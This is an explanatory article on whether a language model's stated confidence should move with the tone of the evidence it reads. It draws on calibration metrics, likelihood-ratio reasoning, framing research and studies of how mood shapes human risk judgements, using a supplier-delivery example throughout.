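# Should a language model's stated confidence follow the tone of the evidence it reads?

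## What are expressed confidence and tone?

Researchers call a phrase or probability that a language model gives for how likely a claim, or its own answer, is to be true "verbalized confidence". For example, a model may answer a question about next month's weather with "probably" or "70%". People and software then act on the answer. Models often give such answers after reading news reports, emails and reviews, which all have a tone. Tone is how a text says something, apart from the facts it reports. It sometimes carries information, and a model updates appropriately when it shifts its probability by as much as that information warrants. Any further shift in response to tone is mood contagion, a term that does not imply that the model feels anything.

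Suppose a purchasing manager asks a model how likely a supplier's next delivery is to be late, and the model has only one report to go on. A calm writer might write, "Four of the last ten deliveries arrived late. The worst was six days late." An alarmed writer with the same records might write, "Four of the last ten deliveries arrived late!! The worst was SIX DAYS late. This is a nightmare." If the model answers 40% after the first report and 55% after the second, the tone has changed its answer. Whether the tone should change the answer depends on what the writer's alarm indicates about facts the report leaves out.

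### What tone could move

Tone could affect more in the model's reply than the probability of a late delivery. It could also affect the model's confidence in its own answer, meaning how sure the model says it is of the figure it has just given. And it could affect the wording. For example, the model may call the delivery record "deeply worrying" and still put the chance of a late delivery at 40%.

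The tone of a report can easily change the probability a model gives for an event without changing the model's confidence in that estimate. Suppose the manager asks how likely the bad outcome is and how far to trust the answer. After reading the calm report, the model replies 40%, with moderate confidence, because ten deliveries make a short record. After reading the alarmed report, it replies 55%, again with moderate confidence, for the same reason.

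Organisations that publish forecasts have long drawn this distinction. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to keep likelihood, the probability of an outcome, separate from confidence, which depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Pielke (2011), in *more fun with uncertainty guidance*, quotes an earlier IPCC example in which authors can have high confidence that a coin toss is about as likely as not to come up heads. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts, forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers find the combination confusing.

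Psychologists make a similar distinction. According to *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1982 separated uncertainty people attribute to the outside world from uncertainty they attribute to their own knowledge. The title of Løhre and Teigen's 2016 paper, *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, expresses the first kind and then the second.

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, a gloomy text can either lower or raise its stated confidence. Suppose the model must answer "late" or "on time" and then give the probability that its answer is right. If it thinks the probability of lateness is 40%, it answers "on time" with 60% confidence. If a gloomy text raises the probability of lateness to 48%, confidence in "on time" drops to 52%. If the text raises it to 70%, the answer changes to "late" and confidence rises to 70%. A finding that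 gloomy texts make models "less confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which claim the confidence was about.

### The parts of tone

Tone has parts of its own. Take the sentence "Four of the last ten deliveries arrived late."

Valence is how positive or negative a text or feeling is. "Unfortunately, four of the last ten deliveries arrived late" is negative, and "Happily, only four of the last ten deliveries arrived late" is positive. A writer can also make the same fact sound positive without emotional words, by writing "Six of the last ten deliveries arrived on time." Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures.

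Emotional intensity is the strength of a feeling, whether positive or negative. "I am furious that four of the last ten deliveries arrived late!" has the same negative valence as "unfortunately" but is much more intense.

Epistemic stance is how certain the writer sounds. A writer might say that four of the last ten deliveries "may have arrived late" or "definitely arrived late". Of these rewrites, only the ones that change the stance bear directly on whether the four deliveries were late. But stance is an imperfect guide to what a writer believes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt and reports that speakers hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and strengthen their claims to persuade.

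Real texts combine these parts. The alarmed supplier report is negative and intense, and its writer sounds entirely sure. Comparing it with the calm report therefore cannot show which part affected the model's stated confidence.

### How researchers obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure expressed confidence is to ask the model for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to each of its four-option questions to give the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess. This works on any model, including those whose internals are not public. The numbers are coarse, though. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61%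 for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Such rounding could hide a two-point effect of tone or make it look like a five-point effect.

A researcher can ask for a phrase instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own earlier answer and had it choose among ten ordered phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Hedges that a model writes unprompted ("I believe", "it might be") must first be translated into numbers, and the translation is unreliable. People use and understand "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, according to Ulmer and colleagues. Official scales also disagree, with "likely" meaning 66–100% to the IPCC and 55–80% to US intelligence analysts. The meaning also shifts with the stakes. In an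 experiment described by Ulmer and colleagues, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. An alarming subject may therefore change what the word conveys even if the model's estimate stays the same, which is a good reason to ask for numbers.

Two other methods ignore what the model says about itself and estimate its internal confidence, the certainty that researchers infer from token probabilities, repeated samples or activations (the numerical states inside the network). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, Kumaran and colleagues read off the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" at the point where the answer was due. For a longer answer the researcher multiplies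 the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

The product of the token probabilities tends to be smaller for longer answers, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, to make answers of different lengths comparable. The measure is also unreliable when a model reasons before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very probable at the end, however doubtful the reasoning was.

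Measuring agreement across samples avoids that problem. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts the matching answers. If seven of the ten match, the confidence in that answer is 70%. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model's uncertainty about the question, which is the spread of the ten answers, from confidence, which belongs to one particular answer. This method takes ten runs, while asking the model to state a number takes one. The extra runs may be worthwhile with reasoning models. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reasoning made agreement a better guide to correctness in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset where a comparison was possible, but made token probabilities a worse guide in most.

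Different methods of measuring confidence can give different results for the same model and question, so anyone making a claim about a model's "confidence" has to name the method behind it.

### Calibration and its scores

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, claims given a 70% probability come true about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. Here are five invented forecasts about deliveries.

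| Stated chance of lateness | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | late | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 80% | late | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 80% | on time | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 30% | on time | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 30% | on time | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

We can check calibration by grouping the forecasts by the probability stated. Of the three deliveries given an 80% chance of being late, two (67%) were late. Neither of the two given a 30% chance was late. The stated probabilities were too high in both groups, but five deliveries are far too few to blame the forecaster.

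The Brier score is the average squared error. With p for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

which here comes to 0.90 / 5 = 0.18. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability.

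Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gaps between the groups' stated and actual rates, and weights each gap by the group's share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |average stated probability − actual frequency|

The 80% group contributes 3/5 × 0.133 = 0.08 and the 30% group 2/5 × 0.30 = 0.12, which total 0.20. This result depends on how one groups the forecasts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also point out, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, that a forecaster can push ECE towards zero by always giving the overall rate. Two of the five deliveries were late, so a flat forecast of 40% has a perfect ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the original forecasts' 0.18, because it doesn't distinguish late deliveries from punctual ones. A third measure, AUROC, measures only how well forecasts make that distinction. It is the chance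 that a randomly chosen late delivery had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen punctual one, with ties counting half. The original forecasts score 0.83 and the flat 40% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

If an alarmed report adds ten points to all five forecasts in the example, the Brier score worsens to 0.23 and ECE to 0.30, while AUROC stays at 0.83. If a soothing report takes ten points off, the Brier score improves to 0.15 and ECE to 0.10. The soothing tone carried no information, and it improved the scores only because the forecasts were too high to begin with. A better calibration score after a change of tone therefore doesn't prove that the model updated appropriately.

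### How well calibrated models are

That example matters only if models are not already well calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recounts early work that left this question open. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, for models tuned to follow instructions, asking for confidence outright could work better than reading token probabilities. By 2024 Xiong and colleagues had found systematic overconfidence, large effects of prompt wording, and no method of asking that was always best.

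Some newer results are better, but they are still uneven. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with a human score of 0.105. That human baseline is weak, since it comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence.

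Question difficulty explains much of the unevenness. Across the 11 somewhat older models that Michael and colleagues tested, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely. In one test, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and states the chance that the guess is within a given number of years of the true age. US life tables supply the correct probability. When the guess had to be within one year, stated confidence was 34% and the correct probability was about 10%. Within twenty years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the correct probability was 92%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

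Calibration error is therefore highest on hard questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on difficult factual questions and found an ECE of 0.43 for GPT-5's numerical confidence and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4's. Sonnet's unprompted hedging had an ECE of 0.54, which fell to 0.20 when the researchers told the model to hedge when unsure. The same instruction had almost no effect on GPT-5's error. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six labs and found that, in one condition, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

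The largest gap between forecast and outcome comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts for the 87 that survived an audit averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would have scored. Some of the gap probably comes from how the problems were selected, since choosing them by a noisy estimate favours those the model overrated. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71.

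Nearly all of this evidence concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, and it may not apply to forecasts about suppliers. The developers' public reports are little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked those for nine recent model families and found no calibration figures.

Ulmer and colleagues give another reason to expect trouble from tone. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and changed only the social setting, so that a model played, for example, an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between settings.

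## When is the tone of a text evidence?

An alarmed tone in a supplier report can point to facts that the report leaves out. If the writer sounds alarmed more often before late deliveries than before punctual ones, an alarmed tone is evidence that the next delivery will be late.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that tendency. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a report that has both facts and a tone:

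odds after reading = odds before × ratio for the facts × ratio for the tone, given the facts

Suppose one in five deliveries from suppliers of this kind is late, so the model starts with a 20% probability that the next delivery will be late. Suppose a record of four late deliveries in ten is three times as common before a late delivery as before an on-time one. The record then raises the odds of a late delivery from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

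To account for the tone, we need to know how this writer usually reacts to such a record. Suppose the writer has sounded alarmed in 60% of reports before a late delivery and 40% of reports before a punctual one. The ratio for alarm is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.125, so the model should answer 53%. But if the writer sounds alarmed in 90% of reports whether or not the delivery is late, the ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 43%.

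A calm tone is also evidence. A writer who is alarmed 60% of the time when a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false is calm 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. A calm report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, which lowers the answer to 33%. A model that knew this writer well could give answers 20 points apart after the alarmed and calm reports without any mood contagion.

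The model usually doesn't know the writer. If half of unknown writers are selective about sounding alarmed and half almost always sound alarmed, an alarmed report has a likelihood ratio of only 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15.

| What the model reads | Ratio for tone | Odds of lateness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts alone | none | 0.75 | 43% |
| Alarm from a selective writer | 1.5 | 1.125 | 53% |
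| Calm from a selective writer | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Alarm from a habitual alarmist | 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Alarm from an unknown writer | 1.15 | 0.87 | 46% |

Suppose a model reads the selective writer's alarmed report and answers 60%, which is 17 points above the 43% that the facts alone support. The alarm justifies ten of those points, and the other seven are mood contagion.

The formula needs the words "given the facts" because writers sound more alarmed about worse records. Across all of a writer's reports, alarm might be three times as common before late deliveries as before punctual ones, but mostly because the records themselves were worse. A model that multiplied the odds by three for the record and by three again for the alarm would count the bad record twice and reach 69%.

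### How wording leaks information

The best evidence that wording can be informative comes from research on framing, in which a speaker chooses between two descriptions of the same fact, such as "four of the ten were late" and "six of the ten were on time". In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a glass that had started either full or empty and now held water to the halfway line. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues repeated the study with 200 people in Japan (*Speakers' choice of frame based on reference point*, 2018) and found an effect size of 0.42, roughly the difference between 50% and 70% of people choosing a phrase.

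"Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, since each is true whenever the other is. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that the right standard is instead "information equivalence", which holds only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between two descriptions. "Half full" and "half empty" don't meet this standard because "half empty" is a clue that the glass used to be fuller, an effect they call information leakage.

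In an experiment described in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a die six times and then described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of participants described the result by its black rolls if black was the rare colour on the die, but only 36% did so if black was the common colour. A listener who hears "black three times out of six" without seeing the die should therefore multiply the odds that black is the rare colour by the likelihood ratio, 0.83/0.36, or about 2.3. This raises a starting probability of 50% to about 70%.

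Listeners do pick up such clues. In another of their experiments, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) reports a Dutch replication in which 84% of people asked for the half-empty cup chose the one that had started full, and 60% of those asked for the half-full cup chose the one that had started empty.

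Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team that was either superb or hopeless. The number of successful projects was the same in both versions, but participants were much more likely to describe the superb team by its success rate and the hopeless team by its failure rate. By the same reasoning, a writer who says that four of a supplier's ten deliveries were late, rather than that six were on time, has probably seen other suppliers do better.

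Tone is a noisy signal, though. In a separate task, Honda and colleagues showed people a picture of a nearly full or nearly empty glass before asking them to describe a half-full one. The picture was unrelated to the second glass but shifted their wording almost as much (0.38) as the glass's real history had. In the version where people first estimated how much water the picture showed, nobody mentioned the picture when explaining their choice of words. A writer who has just come from a bad meeting may well choose gloomier words about a supplier, and a reader has no way to detect the meeting's influence.

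The question a writer is answering also matters. In the Dutch experiments, people describing a current situation tended to name the larger share, while people describing a change tended to name the share that had grown. If the manager asked "How many deliveries were late?", the reply "four of the ten" reflects the question and reveals almost nothing else.

### Does negative news predict company results?

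Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy (2008) ran the best-known test on real texts. In *More Than Words*, they found that the share of negative words in news about a company predicts low earnings. They collected more than 350,000 stories about companies in the S&P 500 share index, published by the *Wall Street Journal* and the Dow Jones News Service between 1980 and 2004. For each company, they counted the negative words in stories that appeared between 30 and three trading days before it announced its quarterly earnings. They then tested whether the count helped predict how far earnings would depart from their past pattern, after allowing for earlier earnings, recent share returns, analysts' forecasts and several other figures.

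Negative words in news stories predicted lower earnings. Earnings were about 0.26 standard deviations lower when the news was two standard deviations more negative than average than when it was two standard deviations less negative. Negative words had about half the predictive effect of recent share returns. The stories might have predicted earnings only because they were more recent than the analysts' forecasts, so the researchers repeated the test using only stories that came before those forecasts. The estimates changed by less than 3%.

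That effect is real but small. If earnings surprises follow a bell curve, very negative news raises the chance of a worse-than-typical quarter from 50% to about 55%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The ratio of 1.5 in the supplier example is generous by comparison.

Even 1.2 probably overstates what tone adds, because a count of negative words mixes tone with fact. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about Microsoft in which five of the 29 words count as negative: "alleged", "abuse", "worse", "sternly" and "antitrust". Even a neutral report of an antitrust case would contain the word "antitrust". Negative words also predicted earnings best in stories about a company's underlying business, which we would expect if much of the information lay in the events described. The study shows that news text adds something to the numbers analysts already have, but not how much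 a writer's tone adds to the facts in the same text.

According to the survey *Textual Analysis in Accounting and Finance* (2016), researchers have linked the language of managers and the media to later share returns, earnings and even fraud. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify company news as positive or negative and built an investment portfolio from the answers. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 4.24, so the classifications contained information. But the model was more optimistic than the evidence justified. When the researchers weakened an internal feature associated with positive sentiment, the model called fewer stories positive and the Sharpe ratio rose to 4.51.

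### Reasons to ignore tone

The main argument against heeding tone is description invariance, the principle that describing the same options in equivalent ways should not change anyone's judgement or choice. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 how easily people violate it. They asked participants to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the first programme. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Most people in this group chose the second programme.

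Sher and McKenzie accept the principle only for descriptions that are information equivalent. They argue that a reader who is told a fact, such as "200 people will be saved", also learns that a speaker chose to put it that way. To see what such a choice reveals, they gave participants a full description of the disease problem, asked which programme they preferred, and had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

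This doesn't explain Tversky and Kahneman's result. Each version of their problem described both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, acknowledge that nobody has shown why such shared wording should favour one programme over the other. They argue instead that people's preferences are often incomplete, so there may be no single best choice for the wording to lead them away from. That defence may be reasonable for choices between programmes, but it helps much less with probabilities, because a delivery turns out to be late or not, and a forecaster who lets irrelevant wording move the forecast will score worse over time.

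McKenzie and colleagues also point out that experimenters usually assign wordings at random, so the wordings are uninformative. The participants don't know this, and neither does a language model. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions in which, for example, a "60% chance" of a good outcome became a "40% chance" of missing it. The models' recommendations changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of cases. The wording came from fixed templates and carried no information about the decision. Still, a model that had learned how people choose their words could shift a little for reasons that are sound outside the experiment. A change in nearly a third of recommendations seems large to explain this way, but the result alone doesn't show how much of it is justified.

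A more practical reason to ignore tone is that some writers choose it to persuade. When Sher and McKenzie told participants to persuade a listener to favour the certain programme, they were more likely to describe the programmes by lives saved. Medical abstracts sometimes contain spin, which makes a study's results sound better than the data support. A rival supplier's sales representative has a reason to sound alarmed about this supplier whatever the truth, so the likelihood ratio for that alarm is close to 1. And if writers learn that a model raises its forecast whenever they sound alarmed, those who want a higher forecast will sound alarmed every time, and their alarm will stop being informative.

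House style causes a similar problem unintentionally. One newspaper may write "crisis" where another would write "setback" for the same event. Tetlock and colleagues took the share of negative words, subtracted its average over the previous year, and divided the result by its usual variation, in case an outlet had changed its style. A model can make a similar adjustment if it has the writer's earlier reports. If it has only one report by an unknown writer, it should treat the tone as weak evidence.

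Repetition can distort the model's confidence even more. Suppose three websites copy the selective writer's alarmed report. The second and third copies add no information, so the model should move from 43% to 53% and stay there. If it treats the alarm in each copy as new evidence with a ratio of 1.5, it reaches 72%, and if it also counts the delivery record three times, it reaches 96%. Tetlock and colleagues merged all of a day's stories about a company into one before counting words, which stops a heavily covered event from counting as many separate ones on that day. Reports from three buyers who had each dealt with the supplier themselves could justify a larger update, since each buyer might know something the others don't.

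### Fuller facts leave less for tone to add

The more of the relevant facts a report contains, the less its tone should matter. The arguments for and against tone largely support this prediction. Suppose the writer is alarmed because the supplier's only van has broken down. Unless the report mentions the breakdown, the alarm is the model's only clue to it. If the report does mention it, the model can weigh the breakdown directly. If the breakdown has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises the odds from 0.75 to 3 and the probability to 75%. The alarm then adds nothing, because its cause is already in the calculation. Statisticians say that the breakdown "screens off" the alarm.

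Leong and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 using descriptions of basketball players, in experiments that McKenzie and colleagues recount. People rated a player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of his shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%", apparently because "made" suggests that a typical player makes fewer. To check this, the researchers asked other participants to read one of the two wordings and estimate a typical player's shooting. They then gave those estimates to another group, along with a neutral description of the player's record. That group's ratings differed in much the same way, even though it had never seen either of the original wordings. The wording had much less effect on readers who knew basketball well, and so presumably knew what a typical player makes, but a medical example swayed them as much as anyone else.

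A result on the disease problem is harder to interpret. In 1995 Kühberger described the certain programme in full, e.g. "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the effect of wording disappeared, as screening off predicts. But the full description balances a cheerful phrase with a grim one, which would also remove an effect of mood.

A writer's wording can sway people even when they have the facts. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 people read that an analysis of about seven million students' test scores had found girls and boys equally good at maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which hints that boys are the standard, and others read the reverse. Given that much data, a journalist's word order should add almost nothing. Yet among readers who didn't cite these comparisons as an influence on their judgement,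 77% picked boys as naturally more skilled after the first wording and 35% after the reverse. Among readers who did cite them, the difference was smaller, 51% against 29%. These gaps exaggerate the change in belief, because participants had to pick one sex and a slight hint could tip the choice. But they do show that readers can infer a writer's opinion correctly and then give it too much weight.

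Having all the facts does not always reduce the ratio for tone to exactly 1. A buyer with twenty years' experience may see a pattern in ten delivery dates that the model misses, so the buyer's alarm would be informative even if the report listed every date. But the model needs some reason to think that the writer reads the facts better than it does, and capital letters do not provide one.

### Hedges are a different kind of evidence

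A writer's hedges usually indicate how much to trust a claim, so a model should normally take them into account even when it ignores the writer's mood.

A hedge changes the ratio for the facts, whereas alarm adds a separate ratio. If the writer says that four of the last ten deliveries "may have" arrived late, perhaps because the warehouse log is incomplete, the ratio for the record might drop from 3 to 2, and the answer would fall from 43% to 33%. If the record were excellent, with a ratio of one third, the answer would be 8%, and a hedge that weakened the ratio to one half would raise it to 11%. The hedge lowers the forecast after bad news and raises it after good news because it reduces the weight of the evidence (how much there is or how reliable it is), which moves the answer back towards the 20% the model started from. Alarm from a selective writer raises the forecast in both cases.

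Real hedges are harder to interpret, because some are mere politeness and others can signal bad news. Li found in 2006 that the words "risk" and "uncertain" in companies' annual reports predicted low earnings, and Tetlock and colleagues got results almost as strong from those two words as from their whole list of negative ones. A company that writes "our outlook is uncertain" is probably describing its prospects as well as the quality of its data. A model that reads a hedge therefore has to work out what the writer is unsure about. If the writer doubts that the log is complete, the model should move its forecast back towards 20%, but it should raise the forecast if the writer doubts that the supplier can find another van.

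## How do mood and framing change people's judgements?

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) reported that people who have just read a sad story give higher estimates of unrelated dangers. Much of the later research on mood and probability starts from this result. It is close to a pure case of mood contagion, because the story changes people's estimates without giving them any relevant evidence.

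### Sad news and unrelated dangers

Johnson and Tversky ran four experiments with 557 participants, who read short stories written like newspaper reports. Some stories described a person's death, for example from leukaemia, in a fire or by murder. The participants then estimated how common many risks were. Those who had read about a death gave higher estimates than those who had not.

Estimates rose about as much for risks that had nothing in common with the story as for those that most resembled it. The researchers had expected the largest increases for the most similar risks. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount.

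This pattern suggests that the stories affected estimates through mood rather than information. A large country has fatal fires every week whether its yearly total is high or low, so a report of one is hardly any evidence about the total, and none about leukaemia. If readers had treated the story as information anyway, or if it had reminded them of similar deaths, they should have raised their estimates most for fires and least for unrelated diseases, whereas a low mood could affect every estimate.

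The argument is indirect, and the effect could still come from information rather than mood. A reader might take a grim story as a sign that the world is more dangerous than they had thought and raise every estimate for that reason. But one story is very poor evidence of that, so the increase would be unjustified even if mood played no part.

### Mistaking a mood for a reaction

Psychologists call a feeling caused by the thing being judged "integral affect" and a feeling carried over from something else "incidental affect". The dread the purchasing manager feels while reading an alarmed report about a supplier is integral, while gloom left over from a newspaper story about a fire is incidental. The manager is equally likely to feel that gloom whether or not the next delivery will be late, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the forecast.

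Integral affect is harder to dismiss, because a feeling about the supplier may reflect something in the report that the manager has noticed but can't name. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes patients whose neurological damage blocks bodily reactions to risky options but leaves most of their reasoning intact. These patients make much worse decisions about risk.

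Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983 that incidental moods affect judgement because people may mistake them for integral feelings, which are reactions to the thing being judged. Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather. This is known as the discounting effect. In *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008) stress that the reminder didn't change people's mood, only whether they treated it as relevant.

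Discounting doesn't always work. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz flashed smiling or frowning faces too briefly for participants to notice. The faces affected ratings of unfamiliar symbols even after the researchers had given participants another explanation for any feelings they had.

The weather result has not held up well. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered the survey. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few effects they found were tiny. The survey did not test discounting, but it suggests the weather usually has little effect for people to discount.

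Västfjäll and colleagues tested a much stronger source of feeling, the 2004 tsunami, which left more than 600 Swedes dead or missing. A few months after the disaster, they asked 105 people in Sweden to write down the first three images that came to mind for either "tsunami" or the neutral word "round". Everyone already knew about the disaster, so reading the word "tsunami" gave them no new information. Those who wrote about it felt sadder and more afraid, and they saw their future as more limited, scoring 4.80 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.22 for the others.

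In a second study, with 125 people, the reminder also raised estimates of risk. Some participants then had to list other major natural disasters. Those asked to list two, which was easy, saw more risk than those asked to list six, which was hard. Västfjäll and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people who struggled to think of disasters to trust their feelings about the tsunami less. But people who can't think of six disasters also have a direct reason to believe disasters are rare, so the result doesn't show that they were discounting a feeling.

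### The affect heuristic

Slovic et al. (2007) argue that people often judge risks by their general sense of whether something is good or bad, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic. They place it alongside the better-known shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman described, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The main evidence is that people tend to see beneficial things as safe and risky things as useless. In reality, risk and benefit more often go together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous technology unless it is useful. In an experiment published in 2000, Slovic's group told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and people also changed their opinion of whichever one they hadn't been told about. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated the experiment in two large studies and again found a strong negative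 relationship between judged risk and judged benefit for all three technologies tested. However, it did not replicate the original finding that telling people a technology had few benefits made it seem riskier. It also found some evidence that the relationship can depend on incidental mood.

If the same habit applies to suppliers, a manager who reads warm praise for a supplier's products will expect it to deliver on time. That expectation may be partly sensible, because a well-run company might both make good products and deliver them on time. So the negative relationship between risk and benefit doesn't prove that feelings cause it.

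Such associations can still influence people who know the correct figure. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Windschitl and Weber in which the context of a risk affected how likely it seemed to people, even when credible experts had given them a numerical estimate.

A related claim, that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability, did much worse when researchers repeated the test. The original 2001 paper reported that people choosing between money and a kiss from a film star were more likely to choose the kiss when they had only a small chance of getting what they chose. Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, found a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications.

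### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky's result suggests that any bad mood makes any bad event seem more likely, but later studies found that different bad moods have different effects. In four experiments reported in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno and colleagues (2000) found that sad people gave higher probabilities to sad events and angry people gave higher probabilities to infuriating ones.

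Lerner and Keltner proposed that each emotion brings its own view of events. Fear goes with a sense that things are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger goes with a sense of certainty and control. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and made cautious choices, whereas angry people were optimistic and took more chances. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both when people were naturally fearful or angry and when the experimenters induced the emotion. If this is right, a report with a frightened tone and one with a furious tone could push a reader's forecast about the same supplier in opposite directions, even though both are negative and intense.

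The best replication gives this account only partial support. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) measured how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful 780 Americans generally were, and asked them to estimate their own chances of experiencing 23 events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful people were more pessimistic, as predicted. Angry people were more optimistic only after the analysis adjusted for how fearful and happy they were. Without that adjustment, they were slightly more pessimistic (a correlation of −0.15).

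For bad events, Lu and colleagues found that both anger and fear went with pessimism even after the adjustment, which fits the simpler idea that negative feelings make bad events seem more likely. This may be the more relevant result for a supplier forecast, since a late delivery is a bad event. The results for hope also didn't match the theory, which implies that hopeful people, because they feel uncertain, should judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do. They were more optimistic than fearful people.

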